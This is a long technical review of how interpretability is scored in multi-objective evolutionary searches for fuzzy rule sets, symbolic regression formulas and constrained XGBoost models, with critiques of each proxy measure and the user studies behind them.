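Ishibuchi and colleagues didn't test whether people could use these rules, but the rules do look easy to use. The score worked well here mainly because the search could only choose among rules made from a fixed vocabulary. In *Single-objective and two-objective genetic algorithms for selecting linguistic rules*, Ishibuchi, Murata and Türkşen (1997) explain that they fixed the vocabulary deliberately, because their earlier searches had used fuzzy sets of many different widths and the resulting rules weren't always easy to put into words. They recommended that human experts choose the words and their membership functions.

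Even with a fixed vocabulary, the rule count leaves out the rules' weights. A second version of the 1995 search also adjusted these weights, and with six rules it classified 149 flowers correctly instead of 146. When two rules apply, the weights help decide which one determines the output, so a reader needs them to predict it.

### Counting conditions as well

When only rules are counted, a rule with eight conditions counts the same as a rule with one. In *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*, Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007) therefore added the total number of conditions as a third objective and searched with NSGA-II. One of their experiments used 768 records from a diabetes data set, half for the search and half for testing. Each run examined a million rule sets, 200 in each of 5,000 generations.

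The final front contained several rule sets with two rules. The shortest had one condition in total and an error of 26.87% on the records used for the search. The longest had six conditions and an error of 19.64%. A search that counts only rules would discard the shortest, because the longest has the same number of rules and a lower error.

On the test records, the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity mostly disappeared, because much of the larger rule sets' apparent gain in accuracy was overfitting. In a run that measured simplicity only by the number of rules, a two-rule set had the highest error on the search records of any set plotted (18.35%), but it did well on the test records (26.51%), where larger sets tended to do somewhat worse. Running the search for 50,000 generations further lowered the error on the search records without reliably lowering it on the test records.

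This search also replaced the fixed vocabulary with four scales, of two, three, four and five words, so "small" had four different membership functions. A single rule could combine "small" from the two-word scale with "medium large" from the five-word scale without affecting either count.

### When "low" and "high" lose their meaning

Many other searches also tune the membership functions to make the rules more accurate. In the greenhouse, tuning might move the peak of "medium" to 26 °C and make "high" reach 1 at 27 °C, so that the two words mean nearly the same thing. It might even swap them, so that the fan comes on at a "high" temperature of 18 °C. In either case, the system would still have two rules with one condition each.

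In *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) trained a neuro-fuzzy system on each of nine data sets, with five rules each and accuracy as the only goal. A neuro-fuzzy system is a fuzzy system whose membership functions are trained step by step, like the weights of a neural network. They then measured how distinct neighbouring fuzzy sets were, using an index on which researchers usually ask for more than about 0.4. The nine systems scored between 0.08 and 0.16. Judged by rule count, they were still as interpretable as five-rule systems whose fuzzy sets are clearly distinct.

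Counting rules also misses complexity in the "then" part of a rule. In one common type of fuzzy system, this part is a formula in the input variables instead of a class or a word. Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems*, note that such systems are more accurate but harder to interpret. An accuracy objective will therefore tend to favour them, and a rule count won't penalise the added complexity.

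### Scores for meaning

Ishibuchi and Nojima (2009) acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to put into a formula than accuracy, because many aspects of a fuzzy system contribute to it. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sorted the proposed measures into four groups. These are the main ones:

| | Rules | Fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
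| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of membership functions, number of input variables |
| Meaning | Consistency, number of rules that apply at once | Distinguishability, coverage, closeness to an accepted definition |

Most of the work they reviewed used the complexity measures. They found no widely accepted measures of meaning, but several candidates.

*Distinguishability* requires each fuzzy set to have a clear meaning of its own and to differ from the other sets for the same variable. *Coverage* requires every possible value to belong to at least one set to some degree. Narrowing the sets makes them easier to tell apart but leaves gaps, and widening them to close the gaps makes them overlap. An index that measured only one of these properties would be easy to satisfy at the expense of the other.

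The designer can instead start with membership functions that people already accept and use an index that falls as tuning changes them. Gacto and colleagues proposed the first such index in 2010. It compares each tuned function with the original by position, shape and area. The index would fall if "high" drifted to 18 °C, even if "high" were still perfectly distinct from "medium". But it is only as good as the original definitions, and it also penalises changes that would make the words clearer.

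### The price of more objectives

Gacto and colleagues recommend multi-objective evolutionary search because it can optimise accuracy, complexity and meaning together. However, a Pareto front becomes less selective as objectives are added. If the objectives were independent, the chance that one of two random models dominates the other would be 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/32 with six. NSGA-II also preserves the extreme solution for each new index, such as the system with the most distinct fuzzy sets, however inaccurate it is.

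With three objectives, the front is still fairly small. When Ishibuchi and Nojima counted conditions as well as rules, the average number of rule sets on the front rose from 9.7 to 17.1 on the diabetes data and from 14.0 to 27.1 on the glass-type data. On two other data sets it hardly changed. Part of the increase came from the finer score that counting conditions gives, rather than from the extra objective. On the heart disease data, the front grew from 11.6 to 22.2 rule sets when the search counted conditions instead of rules, but only to 18.6 when it counted both.

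A designer can avoid extra objectives by turning the indices into constraints. Khaled and colleagues describe a system by Pulkkinen and Koivisto that limits how much neighbouring fuzzy sets may overlap and requires strong coverage. The search then optimises other objectives within those limits.

Interpretability properties can also be built into the models. *Generation of Consistent Sets of Multi-Label Classification Rules* (Miranda, Sardinha and colleagues, 2020) does this for consistency, using ordinary rules with sharp boundaries. In an ordered list, a reader can't interpret the tenth rule alone, because one of the first nine may already have classified the case. The paper's method creates each new rule only in a region that no existing rule covers, so rules never contradict each other and a reader can interpret each one separately. NSGA-II needs no objective for consistency, because every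 rule set it compares is already consistent.

### Same index, different fuzzy sets

A measure of meaning is still only a proxy, and a search can raise it without making the words clearer. Khaled and colleagues calculate the distinguishability of two neighbouring fuzzy sets from their centres *c* and widths *w*, on inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$D=\sqrt{(c_1-c_2)^2+(w_1-w_2)^2}$$

Their method alternates between two goals instead of adding them together. In each round it first adjusts the centres and widths to reduce the prediction error, then moves the centres to bring *D* for each neighbouring pair closer to a target of 0.5. It returns one system per run, not a front. The average *D* reached 0.50 on all nine data sets, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. On power plant data, the share of variance explained fell from 94% to 92%, but on aircraft noise data it fell from 56% to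 43%.

For comparison, they trained 500 systems on the power plant data with a weighted sum of error and distinguishability, and picked one whose average *D* was about 0.50, the same as with the alternating method. Its fuzzy sets bunched together in some places and left large gaps in others, while the alternating method had spread them almost evenly.

One reason is that an average can be high even when some pairs of sets nearly coincide. The formula is also flawed because it gives a higher *D* to sets that differ more in width. Two sets with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 get a *D* of 0.5, even though one lies entirely inside the other. Differences in width also raise the alternating method's score. The method keeps all centres between 0 and 1, so with five sets, neighbouring centres are at most 0.25 apart on average. The rest of the 0.50 must come from differences in width.

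Khaled and colleagues judged the fuzzy sets from plots and didn't test any readers.

### Three fuzzy rules, six ordinary ones

Even if every word is clear, a rule count doesn't reflect how the rules interact. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, translate fuzzy systems into ordinary ("crisp") rules that make exactly the same predictions, and then count those. Their example has two inputs and three fuzzy rules:

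- If *X*₁ is low, the class is 0.
- If *X*₂ is high, the class is 1.
- If *X*₁ is high, the class is 2.

"Low" and "high" don't overlap for *X*₁, so the first and third rules never apply together, but the second can apply with either. This gives four regions. In two of them only one fuzzy rule applies, so one crisp rule is enough for each. In each of the others, two fuzzy rules apply and the one with the higher degree is used, which takes two crisp rules. The total is six crisp rules.

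A person who has only the three fuzzy rules can't predict the class where the rules conflict, because their wording doesn't specify where the class changes. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both 3. With the example's membership functions, *X*₁ is low to degree 0.51 and *X*₂ is high to degree 0.67, so the class is 1. If *X*₁ is 2 instead, it is low to degree 0.77 and the class is 0.

*N* fuzzy rules can correspond to as many as *N* × 2^(*N*−1) crisp rules, which is 12 for three fuzzy rules and 5,120 for ten. The number is usually well below this limit in real systems, but it varies a lot. Five fuzzy rules became 16 crisp rules on the iris data and 63 on a data set of credit applications.

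Whether a Pareto search counts fuzzy rules or crisp rules can change which models survive it. On a data set of telescope readings, one system had six fuzzy rules and an accuracy of 81%, and another had nine and an accuracy of 73%. If the search counts fuzzy rules, the first system dominates the second. But the first corresponds to 143 crisp rules and the second to 83, so if the search counts crisp rules, neither dominates the other and both stay.

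Crisp rules are not necessarily the better thing to count. Readers can get the gist of the example more quickly from the fuzzy version, and some of the crisp rules contain awkward comparisons, such as whether *X*₁ is "more low" than *X*₂ is high. The crisp count is probably a better measure of how hard it is to predict the exact output. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues did no tests with people, so they have no evidence on which count tracks understanding better.

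### NeuroRule

Counting is still common. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used NSGA-II to evolve crisp rule sets that imitate a neural network. The two objectives were agreement with the network and the total number of conditions. They ran the search ten times on each of three medical data sets, with and without the second objective. The table gives averages for networks trained on the middle 90% of the data, which leaves out patients with extreme values.

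| Data | Conditions: agreement only | Conditions: both objectives | Accuracy: agreement only | Accuracy: both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73.3 | 1.9 | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 | 6.5 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 | 13.9 | 71.2% | 71.6% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the conditions in the larger rule sets can't have been useful. Part of the improvement therefore comes from removing unnecessary conditions, which had built up because nothing in the first search favored smaller rule sets. Even so, a rule set with two conditions is almost certainly easier to understand than one with 73.

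The condition count leaves some room for gaming, because a condition may contain coefficients and powers and still count as one. These are harmless when the condition compares one measurement with a fixed threshold, since a reader can rearrange it into a plain cut-off, but they make it harder to read when it compares two measurements, such as whether 0.8 times the square of blood pressure exceeds 1.3 times cholesterol. When several rules apply, the reader also has to add up their coefficients to find the winning class. Kodavanti and colleagues call the condition count a proxy for explainability but didn't test it on people.

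The rule count also doesn't measure whether the rules are faithful, meaning that they describe what the network computes. On breast cancer cases outside the middle 80% of the data, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the concise rule sets 92.5% of the time. Kodavanti and colleagues treat this as a success, which it is if the rules replace the network. But if the rules are meant to explain the network, they misrepresent its output on at least 16.6% of these cases, because two models whose accuracies differ by 16.6 percentage points must disagree at least that often.

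## Formulas scored by a model of human understanding

The researchers who evolved fuzzy rules mostly chose their interpretability scores by judgement and didn't test them on readers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* instead fitted a score to hundreds of people's answers to a quiz about mathematical formulas, then used NSGA-II to look for formulas that scored well.

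### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that predicts one number from several others. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the formula, such as a weighted sum, and the computer fits only the weights. In symbolic regression, the analyst supplies building blocks, such as +, ×, sine, constants and the input variables, and the computer searches for the form as well. Vladislavleva (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming*, considers this freedom an advantage because it can lead to simpler models than fitting polynomials, but also the greatest challenge because it vastly increases the number of candidate formulas.

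The usual search method is genetic programming, which evolves formulas or computer programs. The software stores each formula as a tree. The tree for 3*x* + sin *y* has six nodes (+, ×, 3, *x*, sin and *y*), with the plus sign at the top joining a branch for 3*x* to a branch for sin *y*. Crossover and mutation work as they do with decision trees.

### Counting nodes

The most common interpretability score for a formula is its size, meaning the number of nodes. *GESR* (2026) still compares methods by the average number of nodes in their formulas, and *GENSR* (2026) uses the number of tokens, on the grounds that formulas with fewer tokens are more human-readable.

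Size ignores what the nodes do. Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, give the example of $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$, which has four nodes, and $7x^2+3x+5$, which has nine. Many people could sketch the second curve from school algebra, but few could sketch the first. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), who organised a 2022 competition, admit the same flaw in their own simplicity score in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*. The formula *f*(*g*(*h*(*x*))) has four nodes, while *f*(*x*) + *h*(*x*) × *g*(*x*) has eight and can be easier to reason about.

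If a search penalizes only a formula's size, it will tend to nest functions to reduce error, because a sine or an exponential adds just one node but bends the curve a lot.

Kommenda and colleagues tried other scores with NSGA-II, running it 50 times on each of nine problems with a limit of 100 nodes. When the score counted only variables, the most accurate formulas averaged between 86 and 97 nodes, close to the limit, because the score ignored everything else in the formula. They also designed a score that rises steeply with nesting: a sine or exponential scores 2 to the power of the score of whatever is inside it. On a real data set called Tower, the most accurate formulas averaged 60 nodes with size as the score, 78 with the new score and 94 with the variable count, with nearly the same errors on test data. Kommenda and colleagues then used length to judge how interpretable the formulas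 were, although they had just argued that length is only loosely related to interpretability.

Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, scored the shape of the curve instead. The order of nonlinearity is the lowest degree a polynomial needs to approximate the formula to a chosen precision. A straight line has order 1 and a parabola has order 2. For other functions, the order depends on the range of the inputs. Between −1 and 1, sin *x* stays within 0.01 of the cubic *x* − *x*³/6, so degree 3 is enough for that precision. Over several waves of sin *x*, the polynomial needs a much higher degree.

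On nine test problems, formulas selected for low error and low order predicted much better outside the range of the data than formulas selected for low error and small size. But a smooth curve can still have an unreadable formula. For example, a formula with forty nodes whose terms nearly cancel may trace an almost straight line and get an order of 1. Vladislavleva and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between order and size from one generation to the next, which gave formulas that were both compact and smooth, and kept the number of objectives at two. Kommenda and colleagues consider the order of nonlinearity a rather accurate measure of complexity, but one that takes a lot of computation to calculate for every candidate.

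### A quiz on a thousand formulas

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* instead uses people's mistakes to set the penalty for each part of a formula.

The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas, stored as trees with a depth of at most 4. The formulas used up to four variables, constants (whole numbers from 0 to 10, plus 3.14 and 6.28) and eight operations: +, −, ×, ÷, powers, square roots, sine and cosine. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4.

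Half the questions tested simulatability, that is, whether the person could work out the formula's output. One of them gave the formula

$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28, and asked which of four numbers was closest to the result. (The top is 41 and the bottom is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41.) Other questions of this type asked the respondent to pick the right graph. The remaining half tested decomposability, which is whether a person can make sense of a model's parts. These questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, for instance whether it is always defined or ever becomes negative.

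In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. The researchers recruited them by emailing students and staff at their own institutes and by posting on Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, so the respondents probably know more mathematics than a typical loan officer.

The researchers next described each formula by four counts and pooled all answers about formulas with the same four counts. They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups. Each group's label was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 60% of the answers were right and average confidence was two-thirds, the label was 40%. Finally, they fitted a linear model to the 73 labels:

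$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here ℓ is the number of nodes in the formula, *n*ₒ is the number of operations, *n*_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sine, and *n*_naoc is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly contains another.

To test the fit, the researchers repeatedly left out one group and predicted it from the other 72. The test R² was about 0.55, so the score explained a little over half of the variation between groups. It explains less of the variation between individual formulas, because pooling removes all differences between formulas with equal counts. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ and *x*₁ ÷ (*x*₂ ÷ (*x*₃ ÷ *x*₄)) both have seven nodes and three operations, so they get the same score even if people understand the sum far better than the fraction.

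### What the score makes cheap

The coefficients give the price of every change a mutation can make:

| Change | Nodes | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nestings | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a variable to a sum | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrap a term in a sine | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Nest that sine in another function | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 8.6 |

These weights correct the main flaw of size as a measure of interpretability. If we write *x*² as *x* × *x*, the quadratic $7x^2+3x+5$ scores 74.4 and $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$ scores 57.6, which is the order most readers would choose.

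A sum of 24 different variables scores 58.2, slightly better than $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$. The sum is easy to describe, and a patient person could compute it, so the ranking isn't absurd. But the sum's score is an extrapolation, since no formula in the quiz had more than four different variables.

The score penalises multiplication and division the same as addition, which is harder to defend. Turning *x* into *x*⁵ by repeated multiplication lowers the score by 3.6 points, less than a single sine does, and a product of ten variables gets the same score as their sum, even though the effect of each variable in the product depends on all the others, while the effects in the sum are separate. An accuracy objective will favour products and fractions wherever they predict better than sums, and the score gives them no larger penalty to offset this.

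### The search

The researchers ran NSGA-II with a population of 1,000 for 100 generations, once with the fitted score as the second objective and once with size. They repeated this 50 times on each of 13 data sets. The table gives medians for formulas 5% of the way along the front from its accurate end. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of 1. The penalty is the number of points a formula loses from 79.1, so lower is better.

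| Data | Second objective | Nodes | Penalty | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating needs of buildings | Fitted score | 13 | 6.0 | 0.085 |
| | Size | 8 | 14.5 | 0.132 |
| Tower | Fitted score | 9 | 3.8 | 0.288 |
| | Size | 6 | 8.4 | 0.381 |
| Yacht | Fitted score | 13 | 11.4 | 0.014 |
| | Size | 4 | 7.4 | 0.017 |

At this point on the front, the fitted score led to significantly lower test error on nine of the 13 data sets. The formulas were usually longer, as expected from the score's penalties. On the Tower data the median penalty was 3.8, exactly the penalty for nine nodes of pure arithmetic, so the typical formula there probably contained no sine, exponential or logarithm.

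The yacht data are an exception. There, the size search found formulas less than a third as long, with a better penalty and only slightly higher error. Halfway along the front, its formulas also had lower error.

Two formulas from the heating data give an idea of the difference in style. The most accurate formula in one run with the fitted score was

$$0.017\left(x_1x_3+x_3+x_7+\frac{1.89}{x_5/1.617}\right)$$

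and with size it was

$$e^{e^{\sin x_5}}-\left(\sin(\cos x_4)+x_1-x_7\right)$$

The researchers compared formulas like these from three data sets and concluded that the most complex ones found using the fitted score were easier to interpret than those found using size, or about as easy. That seems right for this pair. But they made the judgement themselves, knowing which search had produced which formula, and didn't ask the people who had taken the quiz to assess the evolved formulas. That would have been the natural independent check, and an easy one because the quiz was already online.

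The lower error does not replace that check. The researchers attribute it mainly to diversity. The fitted score combines four counts, so more formulas can coexist without dominating one another, and the population is less likely to get stuck. The size search may also have been a weak baseline, because of the pile-up of tiny formulas that Liu and colleagues later documented. On the Tower data, its formulas had a median of six nodes and an error of 0.381, while Kommenda and colleagues, who also used NSGA-II with size, reached 60 nodes and an error of 0.144. The comparison is rough, because they allowed twice as many evaluations and took only the most accurate formula from each front, but the gap is large. Some of the improvement credited to the fitted score may therefore come from slowing that pile-up, which is unrelated to how well people understand the formulas.

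### Beyond the formulas in the quiz

The fitted score is open to extremal failure, because the search could build many formulas unlike any in the quiz.

Length is the most obvious difference. The quiz formulas had a depth of at most 4, while evolved ones could grow to 100 nodes. In the reported part of the front, however, the median formula never had more than about 16 nodes, which a tree of depth 4 can hold. A linear score could be badly wrong at 100 nodes, but this experiment gives no sign that it was, because the search rarely produced formulas that large.

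The change of operations probably matters more. The search could use exponentials and logarithms, which weren't in the quiz, and the score treated them as if they were sines. A small change in input can make an exponential inside an exponential grow enormously, whereas a sine inside a sine stays between −1 and 1. The researchers had also removed formulas with exploding outputs from the quiz, so the answers provide little evidence of how people cope with them.

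The logarithms were also "protected" against errors. The software took the absolute value of the input and added a millionth before computing the logarithm. Log(0) is normally undefined, but the model returns about −13.8. Division had a similar safeguard. A reader can therefore apply the printed formula correctly and still get the model's output wrong.

The search also used harder constants, such as 1.617 and −3.235, whereas the quiz used numbers such as 3 and 7, which people can multiply in their heads. Each constant counts as one node, regardless of how hard it is to multiply.

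The full model also includes two constants that the evolved formula doesn't show. Before measuring error, the software applied linear scaling, which multiplies the formula's output by one best-fitting constant and adds another. On the Boston housing data, *x*₁₃ − *x*₆ and *x*₆ − *x*₁₃ are therefore the same model, and someone who sees only the formula can't tell whether raising *x*₁₃ raises or lowers the predicted price. The hidden constants don't affect the ranking, since every formula gets two, but a reader would need them to answer either type of question in the quiz.

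### Learning the score during the search

The same researchers and one new colleague addressed this mismatch in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021). They point out that formulas sampled before a search may not represent those the search later builds. In their system, a person watches the search and repeatedly clicks on the more interpretable of two formulas from it. A small neural network learns from the clicks and supplies the interpretability objective, so the score keeps adapting to the individual user and to the formulas the search is currently selecting.

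The test involved 61 engineering students and two data sets, Boston housing and German credit. A run took about ten minutes. Each student then compared formulas from their own run with similarly accurate formulas from earlier runs that had used either the quiz-based score or size, without knowing which was which. The 2020 experiment had not included a blind test of evolved formulas on people.

For simple formulas from the middle of the front, the choice of score made almost no difference to students' preferences. For somewhat more complex ones, students preferred the personalised formulas to those from the quiz-based score by almost 15% on the housing data and 10% on the credit data. They also preferred the personalised formulas to those from the size-based score by 20% on the housing data, but preferred the size-based ones by about 7% on the credit data. Virgolin and colleagues call the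 overall preference marginal.

The students never compared the quiz-based score with size directly. Going by the margins, it did slightly better than size on the housing data and worse on the credit data. It probably did worse on credit because even the complex formulas there were plain arithmetic, so there was no nesting for it to prevent.

Virgolin and colleagues also had each student's network rank about 9,000 evolved formulas, and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical order and 1 is the average for a random order. Two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average. The networks differed from the quiz-based score by about 0.20 and from size by about 0.25. Every network was first trained on the quiz-based score, which weakens the evidence that this score is closer to people's views than size is.

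Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, later rebuilt the system to handle models other than formulas and tested it on 42 students. In blind comparisons, the students tended to prefer formulas from the quiz-based score or from size to the personalised ones. The network often predicted the students' choices wrongly. It received only about 50 answers per run, against about 100 in the earlier study, and had more to learn from them because it was more general. In simulations, it typically couldn't rank formulas well with fewer than 50 answers. A personalised score avoids the mismatch with old survey data, but users may tire before giving enough answers to train it.

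Both studies asked people which formula they found more interpretable, but neither tested whether they could use it. The students also didn't know what the variables stood for. Preferring the neater formula is some evidence that a person understands it, but much weaker evidence than correctly predicting its output.

### Experts and practitioners

In the 2022 competition, entrants' software produced formulas that used real variables to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. An infectious disease specialist rated each formula from 1 to 5 for agreement with "I trust this model". The winning entry's formula for deaths was a linear model with one interaction between variables.

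This rating has several weaknesses as an independent check. It was about trust, and the screen showed the accuracy, simplicity score and algorithm name beside each formula, so the rating may partly reflect the scores it was meant to supplement. Only one expert rated the formulas. de Franca and colleagues report that even a specialist found it hard to compare so many models, because the specialist first had to decide what counted as interpretable.

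*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) comes closer to testing comprehension. For data on loans and on fraud, participants saw a learned equation (a trimmed product of powers of the input variables) and three simplified rules. They had to identify how a given condition on one variable affected the prediction. For each of the four forms, between 92% and 100% of answers were correct. Participants rated the rules as easier than the equation, but the question was too easy to show whether they also understood the rules better. The 2020 quiz, which asked about outputs and intervals, would have shown larger differences in comprehension between the forms.

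Preferences depended on profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and a point-based one in 29%. AI researchers chose the directional rule 18% of the time and a point-based one 72% of the time. Both groups chose the original equation least often. A lender that adopts a score fitted to mathematically minded volunteers could therefore get formulas that suit the volunteers better than its own staff.

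## Tabular models scored by features, interactions and monotone effects

In the searches over fuzzy rules and formulas, the algorithm built a model and then scored it. Schneider and colleagues mostly reverse this order. Their search first selects which variables a model may use, which of them may interact, and which must affect the prediction in one direction only. The training software then builds a model that obeys these restrictions, so the score largely reflects the restrictions the search imposed.

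The data is tabular, meaning it has rows and columns like a lender's records, and each input column is called a feature. The models come from XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Nobody can read hundreds of trees, but a person may understand such a model from a plot of each feature's effect if the effects are few, separate and simple.

### Three shares

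Schneider and colleagues score each model on three measures, which all run from 0 to 1, with lower values better:

- *Features used* is the share of features whose value can change the prediction.
- *Interactions* is the share of pairs of features that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.
- *Non-monotone features* is the share of features whose effect changes direction. If income has a monotone effect, for example, raising it never raises the predicted risk, whatever the other values are.

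Suppose the lender has four features: income, debt, age, and years in the current job. A model predicts the risk of default from income, debt, and age. Income and debt interact, because a large debt matters less for a high earner. Risk only falls with income and only rises with debt, but it is higher for the young and the old than for people in between. The model uses three of the four features (0.75), has an interaction in one of the six possible pairs (0.17), and has a non-monotone effect for one of the four features, age (0.25).

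If age also interacts with debt, then age and income count as interacting too, because Schneider and colleagues treat interaction as transitive to penalise interactions among three or more features. The second measure triples to 3/6. They also give interacting features the same monotonicity setting, because an unconstrained feature could change the direction of another's effect. If age stays unconstrained, income and debt lose their constraints too, and the third measure also triples, to 0.75.

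### How EAGGA searches

The search algorithm, EAGGA, evolves XGBoost's ordinary settings (such as the number and depth of the trees) together with a grouping of the features. One group holds the features the model may not use. Features in each other group may interact only with each other, and each of these groups has a switch that either forces their effects to be monotone or leaves them unconstrained. The lender's original model has years in the job in the unused group, income and debt together in a constrained group, and age alone in an unconstrained group.

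The loop closely follows NSGA-II, with prediction error and the three shares as objectives. It keeps 100 candidates and makes ten offspring per generation. To recombine two groupings, it copies a group from one parent into the other and deletes the copied features from their old groups. For example, if it copies a constrained group containing only age into a parent with income, debt and age in one free group, the offspring has income and debt in a free group and age in a constrained one. Mutation moves features between groups at random and resets some of the switches.

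XGBoost then trains a model within these limits. According to XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints*, the user supplies a list of feature groups, and features may interact only within a group. Limiting the depth of the trees is a cruder method. A tree of depth two allows interactions between at most two features, but it also can't fit a detailed curve for either. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) points out that interaction constraints allow deeper trees without adding interactions among more features.

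After training, EAGGA inspects every split in every tree and updates the grouping to match the features and interactions the model uses, so a model that was allowed ten features but used six is scored on six.

### Constraints against sampled estimates

The alternative is to estimate these properties by testing inputs. To check whether income has a monotone effect, a program could generate pairs of borrowers who differ only in income and check whether the predicted risk ever moves the wrong way. A test of 1,000 random pairs misses violations 37% of the time if they occur in one pair in 1,000, and 90% of the time if they occur in one pair in 10,000. A search that rewards passing the test will therefore keep models with rare violations as well as models with none.

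Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much such tests miss. They trained nine kinds of model on ten data sets and tested the resulting 90 models with three methods. Two methods tried up to 1,000 more or less random pairs of inputs and found violations in 58 and 42 models. Their own method trained a decision tree to imitate each model, used a logic solver to find where the tree broke monotonicity, and checked the model itself at those points. It found violations in 68 models but missed nine that the random tests caught. At least 77 models were non-monotone, and the better random method missed at least 19 of them.

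Penalising violations during training has a similar weakness. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) notes that a penalty on sampled pairs generally doesn't guarantee monotonicity anywhere else.

Schneider and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the third measure from XGBoost's settings. A feature counts as monotone only if the search constrained XGBoost to make its effect monotone. An unconstrained feature counts as non-monotone even if its effect happens to be monotone. The measure can therefore overstate a model's complexity, but if the software works, it can't understate it, which is the kind of error a search could exploit.

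Software with monotonicity constraints doesn't always produce monotone models. Ten of Sharma and Wehrheim's models came from LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, with these constraints switched on. Two of the ten still violated monotonicity, and both random methods failed to detect the violations.

### Measuring a model from outside

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) had earlier proposed three measures that need only a model's predictions. These measures can therefore compare a decision tree with a different type of model, which a count of leaves can't do.

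Molnar and colleagues count a feature as used if replacing its value in sampled rows with values from other rows changes any prediction. On small decision trees that used one, two or four features, the count was off by an average of 0.28 features with 10 sampled rows, 0.02 with 50, and zero with 500. Where possible, they recommend inspecting the splits, which gives the exact number immediately.

Their other two measures concern degree. They split a model's prediction *f* into an average *f*₀, a separate curve for each feature, and a remainder. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in predictions that the average and the curves, together *f*₁, fail to reproduce:

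$$\text{IAS}=\frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-f_1(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i)-f_0\right)^2}$$

Main effect complexity is roughly the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's curve with straight segments, with more weight given to influential features.

Measuring how strongly features interact can be more informative than counting the pairs that interact. On bicycle rental data, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an interaction strength of 0.06, meaning that separate curves for each feature reproduced 94% of the variation in its predictions. A count of interacting pairs would probably put this forest near the maximum, because its trees combine features freely.

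But averages and tolerances give a search more room to add complexity that barely affects the score. The straight segments have to explain only 95% of a curve's variation, so small ripples don't affect the score. A strong interaction that affects one borrower in a hundred hardly changes the average, although it may matter a great deal to that borrower. A count of interacting pairs would include it in full.

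Molnar and colleagues also ran a Pareto search with these measures, on the quality ratings of 4,870 white wines. It returned 27 models. The most accurate had an average error of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, used all 11 features and had an interaction strength of 0.64. Among the models whose effects were all straight lines, the most accurate had an error of 0.58 and no interactions.

### The benchmark

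Schneider and colleagues compared EAGGA with XGBoost without constraints, a random forest, an elastic net (a linear model that can drop features) and an explainable boosting machine. The last of these fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and then includes a limited number of pairwise interactions. The comparison covered 20 binary classification tasks, with each run repeated ten times, and every method had eight hours on one processor.

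The table gives the share of runs in which at least one model on EAGGA's front dominated the competitor's model on test data. One version of EAGGA could use trees up to depth 20, and the other only trees of depth 2.

| Competitor | Features counted as non-monotone | Dominated by EAGGA | Dominated by EAGGA, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | All | 46% | 36% |
| Elastic net | None | 30% | 28% |
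| Random forest | All it uses | 81% | 74% |
| XGBoost | All it uses | 40% | 31% |

The competitors combined never dominated EAGGA's whole front, and EAGGA had the larger hypervolume on every task. This is unsurprising because each competitor supplied only one model, either an untuned random forest or a model chosen for accuracy alone.

The scoring rule also favours EAGGA. Three of the competitors had no monotonicity constraints, so Schneider and colleagues counted every feature these models used as non-monotone, including any whose effect was monotone. An explainable boosting machine also uses every feature, so it always had the worst possible value on two of the three measures. EAGGA needed only to match its accuracy and number of interactions to dominate it. When XGBoost used every feature and linked every pair, any model that was at least as accurate dominated it. The 40% therefore largely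 reflects accuracy.

The elastic net is the fairest comparison because its effects are monotone and were scored as such. It was also the competitor that EAGGA dominated least often.

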